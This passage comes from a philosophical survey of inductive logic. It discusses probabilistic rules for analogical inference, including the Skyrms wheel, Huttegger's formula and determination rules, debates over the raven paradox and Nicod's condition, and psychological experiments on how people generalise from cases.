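Suppose that the first object is a black raven, and that its resemblance is 1/2 to each description that differs from it in one property and 1/3 to the one that differs in both. The average of these three values is 4/9. With λ = 4, the probabilities that the next object is a non-black raven or a black non-raven each rise from 0.2 to 0.225, and the probability that it is a non-black non-raven falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

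The adjustment stops for a description once the reasoner has seen an example of it, so seeing an example can make another less probable. With λ = 100, observing the black raven raises the probability that the next object is a non-black raven to 0.278. If the next object is a non-black raven, the probability that the object after it is also a non-black raven drops to 0.255. So the rule sometimes violates projectability for complete descriptions. In Niiniluoto's second system, resemblance also affects descriptions whose examples the reasoner has already seen, but Spohn objects that the system violates this form of projectability everywhere.

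Both systems also give up exchangeability. Spohn found this unacceptable where the names stand for fixed individuals we know nothing about, since similarity between kinds is no reason for the order of observation to matter. His own function avoids the other faults by reducing the initial weight of each description according to how much it differs from what the reasoner has seen, but he could not make it exchangeable either. Its analogies are also weak. In his example with four properties, b's chance of having the fourth rises from 0.5 to 0.607 if a has it and matches b in the other three. If a has it but differs from b in one of those three, b's chance rises only to 0.506, and it rises to 0.505 even if a differs in all three.

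### Skyrms's wheel of fortune

Skyrms kept exchangeability by mixing several of Carnap's functions. He imagined a wheel of fortune that can stop at north, east, south or west. If it stops at north, we may suspect a bias towards north, and such a bias would also make east and west more probable than south.

Each of his four hypotheses favours one direction. It gives that direction an initial probability of 1/2, its neighbours 1/5 each and the opposite direction 1/10. With λ = 10, the prediction for direction i after n spins is

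the sum over hypotheses k of w_k × (n_i + 10 × γ_ki) / (n + 10),

where γ_ki is the initial probability of i under hypothesis k and w_k is the current probability of that hypothesis. All four hypotheses start at 1/4. One north changes their probabilities to 1/2 for a northern bias, 1/5 each for east and west, and 1/10 for south. The next spin then has probability 0.4 of being north, 0.218 each of being east or west, and 0.164 of being south.

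The same mixture works for ravens if north stands for a black raven, south for a non-black non-raven, and east and west for the two descriptions in between, a black non-raven and a non-black raven. *An Analogy Principle in Inductive Logic* shows that the functions satisfying its principle for two predicates correspond to solutions of the wheel problem.

Skyrms's mixture is not a full solution, because after some evidence a nearer result supports an outcome less than a farther one does. Suppose the wheel has stopped five times at south and five times at west. If the next spin is east, the probability of north on the following spin is 0.065. If the next spin is south, it is 0.068, although south is opposite north and east is beside it. By then only a southern or a western bias is likely. East is twice as probable under a southern bias as under a western one, whereas another south is only 1.43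 times as probable. So east is the better evidence for a southern bias, which makes north less likely. This reasoning is sound given the four hypotheses, which suggests that the mistake is to expect the nearer result to give more support whatever else one has seen.

The influence of similarity also fades. After 100 norths in a row, west has a probability of 0.018 and south 0.009, so west is still twice as probable as south, but the difference hardly matters. Huttegger explains that under any exchangeable function, the count of one outcome can affect the probability of another only indirectly, through the initial weights. Spohn would not object, because he expects analogy to weaken as evidence grows and to vanish in the limit. He also requires predictions to satisfy Reichenbach's axiom, under which the predicted probability of an outcome approaches its observed frequency if that frequency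 converges. *Analogical Predictions for Explicit Similarity* (2006) also keeps exchangeability, but its system of Carnapian rules covers only a restricted class of similarity relations.

### Huttegger's lasting influence

Huttegger wanted a function in which similarity could matter permanently, and he derived one from explicit axioms. He distinguishes the type of an object, which the reasoner knows in advance, from the outcome she is predicting. With two types, such as ravens and crows, and colour as the outcome, the probability that the next raven has colour i is

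(n_i1 + β × n_i2 + α_i1) / (N_1 + β × N_2 + the sum of the α's for ravens).

Here n_i1 and n_i2 are the numbers of ravens and crows seen with colour i, N_1 and N_2 are the total numbers of ravens and crows seen, and the α's set the initial probabilities. The constant β is how much one observed crow counts as evidence about ravens, relative to one observed raven. The corresponding formula for crows has its own constant, γ.

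Suppose there are three colours, black, brown and white, every α is 1, and β is 1/2. The probability that a raven is black starts at 1/3 and rises to (0 + 5 + 1)/(0 + 5 + 3) = 0.75 after we observe ten black crows and no ravens.

The central axiom is that the prediction depends only on how many objects of each type there were and how many of those had the outcome. Huttegger also assumes that the types of later objects provide no information about the next outcome. He weakens de Finetti's partial exchangeability, on which the order of observations within a type never matters. In Huttegger's system, that order can matter if observations of the other type come in between. With γ also at 1/2, the sequence black raven, white raven, black crow, black raven has a probability of 0.0142. Swapping the white raven and the last black raven raises the probability to 0.0152.

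The formula also violates Reichenbach's axiom. Suppose a reasoner has seen 1,000 crows, all black, and 1,000 ravens, half of them black. The formula gives a probability of 1001/1503, or 0.666, that the next raven is black, and further observations in the same proportions will not bring this down to 0.5. Huttegger accepts this consequence. He thinks the axiom is inappropriate when the types remain dependent on each other, for example when a changing feature of the environment affects how well a treatment works in both men and women.

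This defence requires a strong assumption. A coherent reasoner expects frequencies to settle where her predictions settle. Her prediction for ravens settles on a weighted average of the frequencies among ravens and crows, which can equal the frequency among ravens only if the two frequencies are the same. So someone who uses the formula with a positive β is certain from the start that, if she keeps meeting both kinds, ravens and crows will eventually be black equally often. That is hard to justify for birds, and De Finetti's version, in which the influence fades, seems better for most cases of this sort.

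Huttegger's constants also cannot be negative, so the formula cannot represent the bird species in which a bright male is evidence of dull females. It also doesn't determine how large β should be for a given pair of types. The same question arises for Niiniluoto's resemblances and Skyrms's initial probabilities, and we can hardly answer it without knowing something about ravens and crows.

### Determination rules

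Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, asked what knowledge makes an inference by analogy sound. Two 1982 Mustangs are the same model, with the same engine and in the same condition. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but we can conclude very little about the colour of one from the colour of the other. Someone who has examined a single robin can expect the next to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have the same scratch on its beak. In each example, the degree of similarity is the same for both inferences, so it cannot explain why one is stronger than the other.

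They argue that background knowledge has to justify the conclusion without making the observed case redundant. "All such cars are worth about $3,500" fails the second requirement, because anyone who knew it could value the second car without looking at the first. A determination rule meets both. In its simplest form it says that either every P is Q or no P is Q. A more general form says that any two objects with the same value of F have the same value of G:

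for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

Make, model, engine, condition and year together determine a car's price in this sense. The owner may know this without knowing any prices, and then she can infer from one sale the price of every similar car.

For ravens, the simple rule is "either all ravens are black or none is". Given this rule, one black raven raises the probability that another raven is black to 1. Afshar and Sunehag exclude the rule from background knowledge because it links objects. They allow each half of it, since both halves are in Δ, but a reasoner who knows either half can tell whether another raven is black without observing the first.

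Someone who has such knowledge can still use their rule, because a prior can assign the determination rule any probability short of certainty. In the two-object example, Carnap's prior gives a probability of 2/3 to two ravens having the same colour, which is why observing a black raven raised the probability that the other was black to 2/3.

A reasoner can test whether species determines colour before knowing the colour of ravens by observing other species, whereas observing ravens alone supports one half of the simple rule at the expense of the other. In *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn propose a scheme that works with both deductive and probabilistic logic. They base the inference on a more general hypothesis that connects one range of properties, such as species, with another, such as colour. Suppose that a reasoner gives this hypothesis a probability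 of 0.1, and that if it is false, each bird independently has a 1/2 chance of being black. She then examines two birds from each of five other species, and the two match in every pair. This was certain if species determines colour and had a probability of 1/32 if not, so the probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.78. After she sees one black raven, the probability that the next is black is 0.89. Without the other birds, it would have been 0.55.

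Everything she observed in this example was a fact about a separate bird. The link came from her prior, and the observations strengthened it.

Davies and Russell admit that many determination rules have exceptions, such as the rule that nationality determines native language. Their examples are also consistent with the rule of analogy, which requires only that the probability rise, however slightly. Learning that one Mustang is red may well make it slightly more likely that another is red. But facts about the subject can affect the direction of the change in probability as well as its size. If one Mustang has a particular number plate, another certainly does not, because no two cars have the same plate.

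### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks such examples show that the search for a general rule is a mistake. In *Analogy* (Norton 2011), he calls the traditional scheme "bare analogy": two things share some properties, one has a further property, so the other has it too. Good and bad arguments both fit this scheme. Dark patches on the moon look like seas but contain no water, and whales resemble fish but do not have gills. Nineteenth-century physicists reasoned that light, being a wave like sound, must have a medium to carry it, but there was none. Requiring a causal connection would not have prevented this error, because waves in air and water do depend causally on their medium.

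Norton holds that an analogical inference is good because of a fact about the two systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, grow, and join the advancing bright edge. He compared them to mountain peaks on earth, which catch the sun before the plains do. The fact of analogy here is that the moving dark shapes are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. From this fact and the distance of a bright point from the edge, Galileo could use simple geometry to calculate the height of the mountain, and he found heights of up to about four miles. The earth plays little part in the argument, and Norton remarks that a head turning in lantern light, with the tip of the nose lit first, would have served as well.

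His second example is the Reynolds analogy in engineering, according to which a moving fluid loses momentum and heat by the same mechanism. The analogy is written f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers use the equation because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. They test the analogy by measuring both, not by weighing the similarities between heat and momentum against the differences. They have found that the equation fails for smooth (laminar) flow and for liquids in turbulent flow, and is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow.

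The two cases support Norton's claim that scientists treat an analogy as something to investigate. They are weaker evidence against general rules, because in both the inference becomes almost deductive once we accept the fact of analogy. The uncertain step is accepting that fact, which required Galileo to judge how likely it was that something other than shadows could produce the pattern. He suggested that a dense vapour might surround the moon, and Norton notes that such a layer could in principle have bent light to create false peaks. Norton identifies what Galileo had to find out but gives no general way to measure how strongly his observations supported the fact of analogy.

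### Bartha's middle position

Paul Bartha agrees with much of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), he writes that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inferences, or even a plausible candidate. He also distinguishes the functions of Carnap's successors from the analogical arguments scientists use. But he believes general criteria can help us evaluate such arguments.

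Hesse had earlier distinguished horizontal relations, which are the similarities between the familiar system and the new one, from vertical relations, which connect the properties within each system and are usually causal. Bartha relies mainly on the vertical relations. According to Norton's summary, he requires a clear connection in the familiar system between the shared properties and the one to be inferred. This connection may be predictive, explanatory, functional or merely a correlation. There must also be no compelling reason why it would fail to hold in the new system.

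One of Bartha's examples shows how the criteria apply. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and he conjectured that it would also relieve pain. Morphine produced both effects, meperidine had a similar chemical structure, and he knew of no reason why it would produce one effect without the other. The argument therefore meets both criteria, and later tests confirmed the conjecture.

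Bartha also distinguishes between using an analogy to raise the probability of a hypothesis and using it to show only that the hypothesis deserves investigation. Schaumann needed only the second. Afshar and Sunehag's inequality concerns the first, so an analogy can meet Bartha's standard even if no one can give the probabilities in the inequality.

Norton replies that the list of criteria keeps growing but is never complete, and that at crucial points the user must still balance them by intuition. He adds that Bartha describes the vertical relations as inferences, some of them inductive, so a complete theory of analogy would also need a theory of every other kind of induction. These are objections to the criteria as a formal theory. The criteria are still useful as a guide to which facts to look for, and Norton's view is compatible with that use.

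### Can the facts enter through the prior?

A defender of probability functions can accept everything Norton says about Galileo and the engineers. If facts about a subject determine which analogies are good, the reasoner can include those facts in her background knowledge or assign them a prior probability. Let S be the hypothesis that the dark shapes are shadows. If S and the observations together entail that there are mountains, then, given the observations, the probability of mountains is at least that of S. If Galileo is 90% sure of S, he should be at least 90% sure of mountains. The example of the birdwatcher who studied five other species shows how evidence can support a fact that makes an analogy good, and by how much.

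The reply succeeds as a point about representation. A prior can express any coherent pattern of analogies, including one with no analogy between the scratched beaks of two robins. It can therefore also express bad analogies, and someone with the wrong prior will draw them without being inconsistent. The reply defends the use of probability in analogy, but it doesn't show that a single formula could determine which analogies to draw.

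Spohn had reached much the same conclusion in 1981, while trying to construct such a formula. With 16 complete descriptions, his formula leaves the user to choose 120 distances between them, two constants and a mathematical function. He doubted that intuition could guide these choices. For example, if two things already differ in many ways, we might expect them to be alike in what remains, or to differ there too. He compared these alternatives to gravity, which weakens with distance, and the pull of a stretched spring, which grows with it, and he saw no general reason to think that analogy works like one and not the other. He thought that good analogies come from a thorough study of the subject, and that anyone who tries to include them in inductive logic therefore ends up with the subjectivist view of probability.

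Norton goes further and denies that the reasoner always has probabilities to start with. As he describes the Bayesian approach, its defenders supply probabilities by default, whereas his own theory permits them only where background facts warrant them. Otherwise, we risk mistaking precision we have manufactured for precision in the world. This warning applies to several of the figures above, since no fact about birds required η to be 1/2 in Hesse's mixture or β to be 1/2 in Huttegger's formula. It applies less to a bare inequality such as the rule of analogy, which requires the probability to rise but does not specify by how much.

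Hesse's argument about ignored differences brings out a difficulty that Norton's theory also faces. We learn the facts that license an analogy partly by induction, and that induction needs further facts to license it. A Bayesian can stop at a prior, for which she may have no justification, whereas Norton has to keep citing facts or accept some without inductive support. Neither side can show that its starting point is right, though Norton's demand for facts at least gives the reasoner something to investigate.

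Recent formal work relies less on a single measure of analogy. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) study a Bayesian model in which evidence from one system bears on a hypothesis about another. In some circumstances, believing the two systems to be more alike reduces the support that the evidence gives. In their second model, greater believed similarity always increases the support, and they argue that the two models capture different types of analogical inference. This supports part of Norton's case, because someone has to decide which model suits the subject. But it also shows that formal models can reveal something unexpected, since few people would have guessed that greater similarity could weaken an analogy.

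In *Analogical reasoning*, Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) return to an idea from Carnap's last work. Carnap had stopped trying to define analogy by the form of sentences alone and introduced attribute spaces, in which colours, for example, are regions at measurable distances from one another. Such a space gives the similarity functions a source for their distances that does not depend on the case at hand, which they had lacked. The reasoner would still have to decide when a distance matters. Orange is closer to red than to green, so someone who likes red peppers but not green ones can reasonably expect to like an orange one. The distances are the same for chairs, but they give her no reason to expect an orange chair to be as comfortable as a red one.

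## Thought experiments: do the rules match intuition?

Thought experiments test rules of induction against intuitive judgements, such as that an orange chair need not be as comfortable as a red one. People who make this judgement rely on what they know about chairs, but the test is fair only if they use exactly the knowledge that the example specifies. If a rule applies only to separate-object background, a case whose background links objects to one another cannot count against it.

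### Good's two populations

*The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (Good, 1967) describes two possible worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no crows of any other color, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow, and a million other birds. A randomly chosen bird is 9.99 times as likely to be a black crow in the second world, so finding one lowers the probability that all crows are black from 0.5 to 0.091.

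Good also explained why a black raven nevertheless seems to support the law. He split the observation into two steps. Learning that the bird is a raven lowers the law's probability from 0.5 to 0.0909, because ravens are ten times as common in the second world. Learning that the raven is black then raises it to 0.0910. The second step can never lower the probability, because the law implies that the raven is black, but the first can lower it by any amount.

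This verdict is hard to disagree with. But the background restricts the whole population to one of two sets of totals, so it is not separate-object background. The case is therefore not a counterexample to the limited version of Nicod's condition.

### Hempel's reply

In *The White Shoe*, Hempel (1967) replied that Nicod's condition concerns a favourable instance by itself, whereas Good's evidence also included the description of the two worlds. Adding information to a favourable instance can make the combined evidence unfavourable, as in "c is a black crow, and d is a crow that is not black". It seemed "undeniable" to Hempel that a black crow, taken alone, supports the law.

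His comparison is misleading. The sentence about d refutes the law by itself, so the black crow makes no difference. In Good's case, the description of the two worlds leaves the law's probability at 0.5, and the black raven lowers it. Fitelson (2006), in *The Paradox of Confirmation*, adds that Hempel's original 1945 warning was about using extra knowledge of the observed object, such as already knowing that it is not a raven. Fitelson thinks the warning did not exclude population statistics, since they are not knowledge of that kind. Hempel's 1967 reply therefore defends a narrower condition than he first seemed to have in mind.

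### A newborn baby

Good (1968), in *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*, responded to the challenge by imagining a reasoner with no background knowledge. In the passage that Fitelson and Hawthorne quote, this reasoner is an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic, English and probability. She defines "raven" in detail and concludes that there are very probably no ravens, and therefore that it is very probable that all ravens are black. But if there are ravens, they may well come in several colours, so discovering even a black one would make the law less probable.

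Suppose, for example, that her world contains 1,000 things. She gives a probability of 0.001 to ravens being possible. If they are, each thing has a 1% chance of being a raven, and she thinks it equally likely that all ravens must be black and that each has an even chance of being black. The law then starts with a probability of 0.9995. It falls to 0.502 when she learns that some object is a raven and recovers to 0.669 when she learns that the raven is black. Over the same two steps, the probability that a second raven would be black rises from 0.75 to 0.833.

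This case falls within separate-object background, because the baby knows nothing and everything comes from her prior. Fitelson and Hawthorne call it "rather lame", because Good had no theory of which probabilities are correct without any background knowledge. They think Hempel's challenge went unanswered until Maher's 2004 function supplied such probabilities. But Hempel had no such theory either when he called the support from a lone black raven undeniable. Good needs only the weaker claim that the baby's beliefs are reasonable, and Maher's point that "raven" is a very specific description supports that claim.

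### The walnut and the ogre

Afshar and Sunehag reduce the question about a law to one about a single unseen object. They first ask whether seeing a round walnut should make it less probable that an unseen object is a walnut that is not round. Their answer is "Indeed yes", so by their Theorem 3.1 Nicod's condition holds for "all walnuts are round". They then swap the properties and ask whether seeing a round walnut should make it less probable that an unseen object is round but not a walnut. Their answer is "Arguably not", although a round walnut is also an instance of "all round things are walnuts".

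The authors think that finding an old ogre would definitely not support the law "all ogres are old", because it would make young ogres easier to believe in. They conclude from Theorem 3.2 that in a large world an old ogre counts against the law.

In all these cases the background describes examined objects one at a time, so it is separate-object background. The answers differ because of what we already believe about walnuts and ogres. The probability that an unseen object is a misshapen walnut is the probability that it is a walnut times the probability that a walnut is misshapen. One more walnut hardly changes the first factor for someone who has seen thousands. For someone who had never heard of walnuts, the first factor could rise by more than the second falls, as it does for us with ogres. Afshar and Sunehag suggest that the difference may be due to the low prior probability we give to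 ogres.

Theorem 3.2 does not quite cover the ogre, because it requires an observation to have the same effect whatever else we have observed. After a hundred old ogres, another would probably make us more confident that all ogres are old. The first old ogre is still a good counterexample to Nicod's condition, as the calculation for the baby shows.

### What the background must contain

Fitelson and Hawthorne give the exact condition under which a black raven supports the law. Let K be the background knowledge, H the law, and p the probability that a raven is black if the law is false. A black raven is as probable as a raven if the law is true, and p times as probable if it is false. A black raven therefore supports the law exactly when

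pr(a is a raven | H.K) / pr(a is a raven | not-H.K) > p.

A black raven can support the law even if the law's truth makes ravens rarer, but only up to a limit. In Good's two populations, the ratio is 0.1 and p is 0.999. For the baby, the ratio is about 0.0005 and p is about 0.5. The limit is tight when exceptions would be rare even if the law were false. If 99% of ravens would still be black, a black raven counts against the law once the law's truth makes ravens more than 1% less common.

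For an object that is neither black nor a raven, such as a green apple, the corresponding ratio is the probability of drawing a non-black thing if the law is true divided by the probability if it is false. The object supports the law only if this ratio exceeds the share of non-black things that would not be ravens if the law were false. In our world that share is so close to 1 that a tiny difference between the number of black things expected if the law is true and the number expected if it is false determines whether the apple supports the law or counts against it.

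These conditions apply only when the reasoner does not yet know the object's kind or colour. They therefore do not cover the earlier objection that the colour of an object already known not to be a raven seems to be no evidence about ravens. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, and Fitelson share that judgement for an object drawn from the non-ravens.

Fitelson reports that the colour of a known non-raven is exactly irrelevant on both of Maher's probability functions, but this is true only of the 1999 function, not the 2004 one. In Maher's two-object example, learning that a known non-raven is not black raises the probability of an exception from 0.000600 to 0.000611. This happens because colour may be unrelated to kind, in which case any non-black thing suggests that non-black things are common. Weak projectability allows this tiny effect. People who feel that the shoe's colour tells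 us nothing about ravens may be unable to distinguish such a small effect from none.

### The bag with four non-black objects

Afshar and Sunehag think Good's examples depend on arguably implausible background knowledge, and they rely more on an example about a bag of objects. We know that exactly four objects in the bag are not black, so there are four possible exceptions to the law that all the ravens in the bag are black. If we draw a green apple, it removes one possible exception and, by projectability, makes it more likely that the other three non-black objects are not ravens either, so it supports the law. If we draw a black raven instead, it removes none of the possible exceptions and makes ravens seem more common, so it cannot support the law.

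Suppose the bag holds ten objects, and the reasoner thinks colour is unrelated to kind and considers every chance of an object being a raven equally probable. The law's probability starts at 0.2. A green apple raises it to 0.4, and a black raven lowers it to 0.067.

The count of four is outside separate-object background, but for this law it has the same effect as a list of the four objects if the prior is exchangeable. A more serious problem is that the reasoning uses projectability at the decisive step. Readers who agree with it have found only that applying projectability to the bag leads to a conclusion they can accept, which is weaker support than a match with an independent judgement.

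Afshar and Sunehag admit that some readers who learn that there are exactly 7 million non-black objects may still think that black ravens support the law, perhaps because they know that ravens are animals and that animals of one kind often have similar colours. The larger number alone cannot explain this change of verdict, because for a reasoner who thinks colour and kind are unrelated, a black raven divides the law's probability by 3 when there are four non-black objects and by about 3.5 million when there are 7 million. The larger number probably makes readers think of the real world and what they know about birds.

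Such knowledge can reverse the result even for the small bag. Suppose another reasoner is 90% sure that ravens are alike in colour and thinks that, if they are, it is equally likely that all are black and that none is. She gives the other 10% to the possibility that colour and kind are unrelated. Observing a black raven now raises the law's probability from 0.56 to 0.83. In this example, a black raven supports the law for anyone more than about 55% sure that ravens are alike.

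### Is Nicod's condition mistaken for analogy?

If Nicod's condition fails in so many cases, why does it seem obvious? Afshar and Sunehag conjecture that people confuse it with reasoning by analogy. The sentence "a black raven confirms that any raven is black" can have either of two meanings:

- Analogy: for every b, pr(b is black | b is a raven, and a is a black raven) > pr(b is black | b is a raven).
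- Nicod's condition: pr(every raven is black | a is a black raven) > pr(every raven is black).

The two rules differ in the position of "every". In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, every ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but the probability that every ticket loses is zero. The rules also differ in the meaning of "if". In the law, "if b is a raven, b is black" is true of anything that is not a raven. In the rule of analogy, "if" introduces a supposition, and only cases in which b is a raven count.

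The baby's beliefs show the effect of each difference.

| Statement | Before the black raven | After it |
|---|---|---|
| b is black, supposing that it is a raven | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| b is not a non-black raven | 0.9999975 | 0.9983 |
| No object is a non-black raven | 0.9995 | 0.669 |

The probability already falls in the second row, which is about a single object. So in the baby example, the two meanings of "if" are enough to make the rules differ, and the position of "every" only makes the fall larger.

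The conjecture fits the baby and the ogre well. Someone who has just seen an old ogre may think "so ogres are old", which is a sensible expectation about the next ogre but a poor reason to believe the law. Maher's 2004 example has the same pattern. The other cases fit less well, because in them the two rules succeed or fail together.

| Case | Another raven is black | All ravens are black |
|---|---|---|
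| Good's two populations | 0.99909 → 0.99901 | 0.5 → 0.091 |
| Newborn baby | 0.75 → 0.833 | 0.9995 → 0.669 |
| Bag, colour unrelated to kind | 0.6 → 0.556 | 0.2 → 0.067 |
| Bag, ravens probably alike | 0.6 → 0.873 | 0.56 → 0.83 |

Analogy fails in the first row because seeing a black raven makes the world with the white raven more likely. It fails in the third because the observed raven is one of the six black objects, which leaves only five others. Both backgrounds fix totals, so neither failure counts against analogy as Afshar and Sunehag limit it. But a reader who still feels that a black raven should support the law in these cases cannot be relying on a true principle of analogy. Good's explanation covers all four rows, since finding that a known raven is black supports the law in each.

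The conjecture is better at explaining why the raven paradox surprises people. If they confused Nicod's condition with Good's principle, the green apple should not trouble them much, because finding that a known non-black thing is not a raven also supports the law, however we word it. If they have analogy in mind, they accept that a green apple makes other non-black things less likely to be ravens, but see no reason to conclude anything about the colour of ravens. The two explanations are compatible, since different people may make different mistakes. Neither Good nor Afshar and Sunehag offer evidence of how people interpret the sentence, which would have to be tested by experiment.

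### Intuition and hidden knowledge

Hempel thought that the raven paradox seems paradoxical partly because readers use information they should ignore. Afshar and Sunehag explain disagreement about the bag in the same way. Anyone can defend almost any rule by attributing every awkward judgement to hidden knowledge, so the defence is worth taking seriously only if whoever makes it identifies the hidden belief and shows that changing the belief changes the judgement. The belief that ravens are alike in colour passes this test, so the disagreement about the bag becomes a question about birds rather than intuitions.

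Vranas describes two views on how learning a law should affect our estimates of how common things are. Richard Swinburne thought that learning that all ravens are black should make us expect more black things and fewer ravens. James Woodward thought that learning that all masses obey the inverse square law should not change our estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas finds neither argument compelling, because someone who rejects the conclusion can reject the premise. The disagreement matters for Nicod's condition because whether an instance supports a law depends on these estimates.

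Philosophers also disagree about black things that are not ravens. The usual probabilistic solution to the paradox implies that a black shoe counts very slightly against the law. Vranas quotes verdicts on this result ranging from "awkward" to "a debilitating weakness", but does not find it embarrassing, because the effect is minute. Weak projectability rules out any such effect when the reasoner knows how many ravens there are.

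Intuition is more reliable when the effect is large and the background is explicit, as in Good's two populations. But the rules of induction are inequalities, so a change of one part in a billion counts the same as a change from 0.5 to 0.091. Nobody can tell by intuition whether a single shoe raises the probability of a law about ravens by one part in a billion or lowers it by as much. In such cases, calculating from stated beliefs is more reliable than judging the case directly, and intuition is more useful for judging whether those beliefs are reasonable.

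## Psychological experiments: how people generalise from cases

Philosophers who call a rule intuitive are usually relying on their own judgement and that of colleagues. Psychologists have asked many other people, mostly students, how far they would generalise from given cases. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit 2000) reviews 25 years of this research, and one of its four questions, what makes a property projectable, is close to Goodman's. The experiments rarely test a rule of induction directly, because the rules compare a probability before some evidence with the probability after it, while most experimenters ask only for a judgement after the evidence, or ask which of two arguments is stronger.

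### Birds, islanders and a rare element

In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read, for example, that they had met a blue bird called a shreeble, and estimated what percentage of the island's shreebles were blue. Other questions concerned the birds' nests, the men of a tribe called the Barratos, and a rare element called floridium. Some students read about one case of each kind, and others about three or 20. Every case had the property in question.

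After reading about a single sample of floridium, students most often estimated that 100% of floridium would burn with a green flame and that 100% would conduct electricity. Their most common estimate for the Barratos' skin colour was also 100% after a single case. Students who had read about 20 blue shreebles or 20 obese Barratos generalised less than those who had read about one sample of floridium. The number of cases had a clear effect only for obesity, where more cases led to higher estimates.

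The students also gave reasons for their estimates. The table combines the answers for all three sample sizes and leaves out students who gave other reasons, such as merely restating the evidence.

| Property | Students who said the kind was uniform | Their average estimate | Students who said it varied | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
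| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

For a coherent reasoner, the expected percentage of blue shreebles is the probability that a shreeble picked at random is blue. The students knew that the observed and unobserved birds were all shreebles, so the task matches the safer form of projectability, in which the reasoner knows the same things about both objects. It matches reasoning by analogy equally well, if the reasoner may already know that a is a shreeble. But it tests neither rule completely, because nobody estimated the percentage before meeting a shreeble. The effect of further cases on the obesity estimates agrees with both rules, and the lack of a clear effect for floridium is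 expected when one case has already raised the estimate to 100%.

The results count against using one of Carnap's formulas with the same λ for every kind of thing. If λ is 2 and all 20 men observed are obese, the next man has a probability of at least 20/22, or 0.91, of being obese, however unlikely obesity was at the start. After one sample burns green, the probability that the next one will is (1 + 2γ)/3, where γ is the initial probability of a green flame. This exceeds 0.91 only if γ is above 0.86, and hardly anyone would be so sure in advance that an unknown element burns green. The students evidently expected some kinds to be more uniform than others. Nisbett and colleagues put the belief about elements in the form of a determination rule: either all samples of an element conduct electricity or none do. Although the island was imaginary, the students drew on what they already knew about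 chemistry and people, so their differing estimates are consistent with projectability.

A second experiment tested more directly whether one case changes expectations about others. The experimenters showed 115 Michigan students videotapes in which a male student chose between two options, such as listening to rock or to classical music. The viewers then estimated how many of 100 participants would choose each option. Half saw one set of choices and half saw the opposite set. This design makes an initial estimate unnecessary, because the initial probability that someone chooses rock must lie between the probability after seeing another person choose rock and the probability after seeing another person choose classical. If the probability is higher after seeing rock chosen than after seeing classical chosen, then seeing rock chosen has raised it above its initial value, as strong projectability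 requires.

Viewers who believed the men came from Ohio State University generalised somewhat more than those who believed they came from Michigan, the viewers' own university. The difference was only marginally significant, but it resembled one that Quattrone and Jones had found in 1980 with students at Princeton and Rutgers. People probably see their own university as more varied. Viewers who had first listed the most common academic subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the men's supposed university generalised significantly more, mainly about Michigan.

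The viewers wrote these lists from memory, so making them gave them no new information. A reasoner who only conditions a fixed prior on evidence would not have changed her expectations. People's conclusions from a single case therefore depend partly on what they have just been thinking about. This is also a problem for thought experiments, such as the one about the bag with four non-black objects.

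### Which similarities matter

Reasoning by analogy allows an inference from any property that two objects share, but people are more selective. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, told participants that one kind of animal had a certain property and asked how probable it was that another kind had it too. The inferences were strongest when the kind of similarity matched the kind of property. Chickens were a better guide than tigers to the anatomical properties of hawks, but tigers were the better guide to behaviour, such as when an animal feeds, presumably because tigers and hawks both hunt.

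The formal rule can be applied by treating each kind of animal as a single object. Chickens and hawks share the property of being birds, and tigers and hawks share the property of being predators. The results are consistent with the rule, because it requires each inference to raise the probability of its conclusion but does not determine which should raise it more. The results conflict with any theory on which one fixed measure of similarity determines the strength of every analogy, because on such a theory the animal that was the better guide to the hawk's anatomy would also be the better guide to its behaviour.

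The participants again used background knowledge, this time about what anatomy and hunting depend on. This supports both Davies and Russell's view that an analogy depends on a belief about which properties determine which others and Norton's emphasis on facts about the subject, at least as descriptions of how people reason.

### When an extra case weakens the conclusion

In *Category-Based Induction* (1990), Daniel Osherson and colleagues used biological properties so unfamiliar that participants would have no opinion about which animals had them. Participants judged that if flies had such a property, this was a good reason to think bees had it too. They thought the argument was weaker when its premises were that both flies and orangutans had the property.

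Osherson's group explained such judgements with a model in which the strength of an argument depends on how similar the animals in the premises are to those in the conclusion, and on how well the animals in the premises represent the smallest familiar category that includes every animal mentioned. With flies and bees, that category is insects, which flies represent fairly well. Adding orangutans widens it to animals in general, which flies and orangutans represent badly.

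This result bears on projectability as Afshar and Sunehag formulate it. Let F be "is an insect" and G be the unfamiliar property, and treat each kind of animal as one object. The reasoner's separate-object background is that flies are insects with G, bees are insects, and orangutans are not insects. She then learns that orangutans have G. By weak projectability, this must not lower the probability that bees have G. Both arguments start from the same initial probability for bees, so people who find the longer argument weaker seem to think that learning about orangutans does lower the probability that bees have G.

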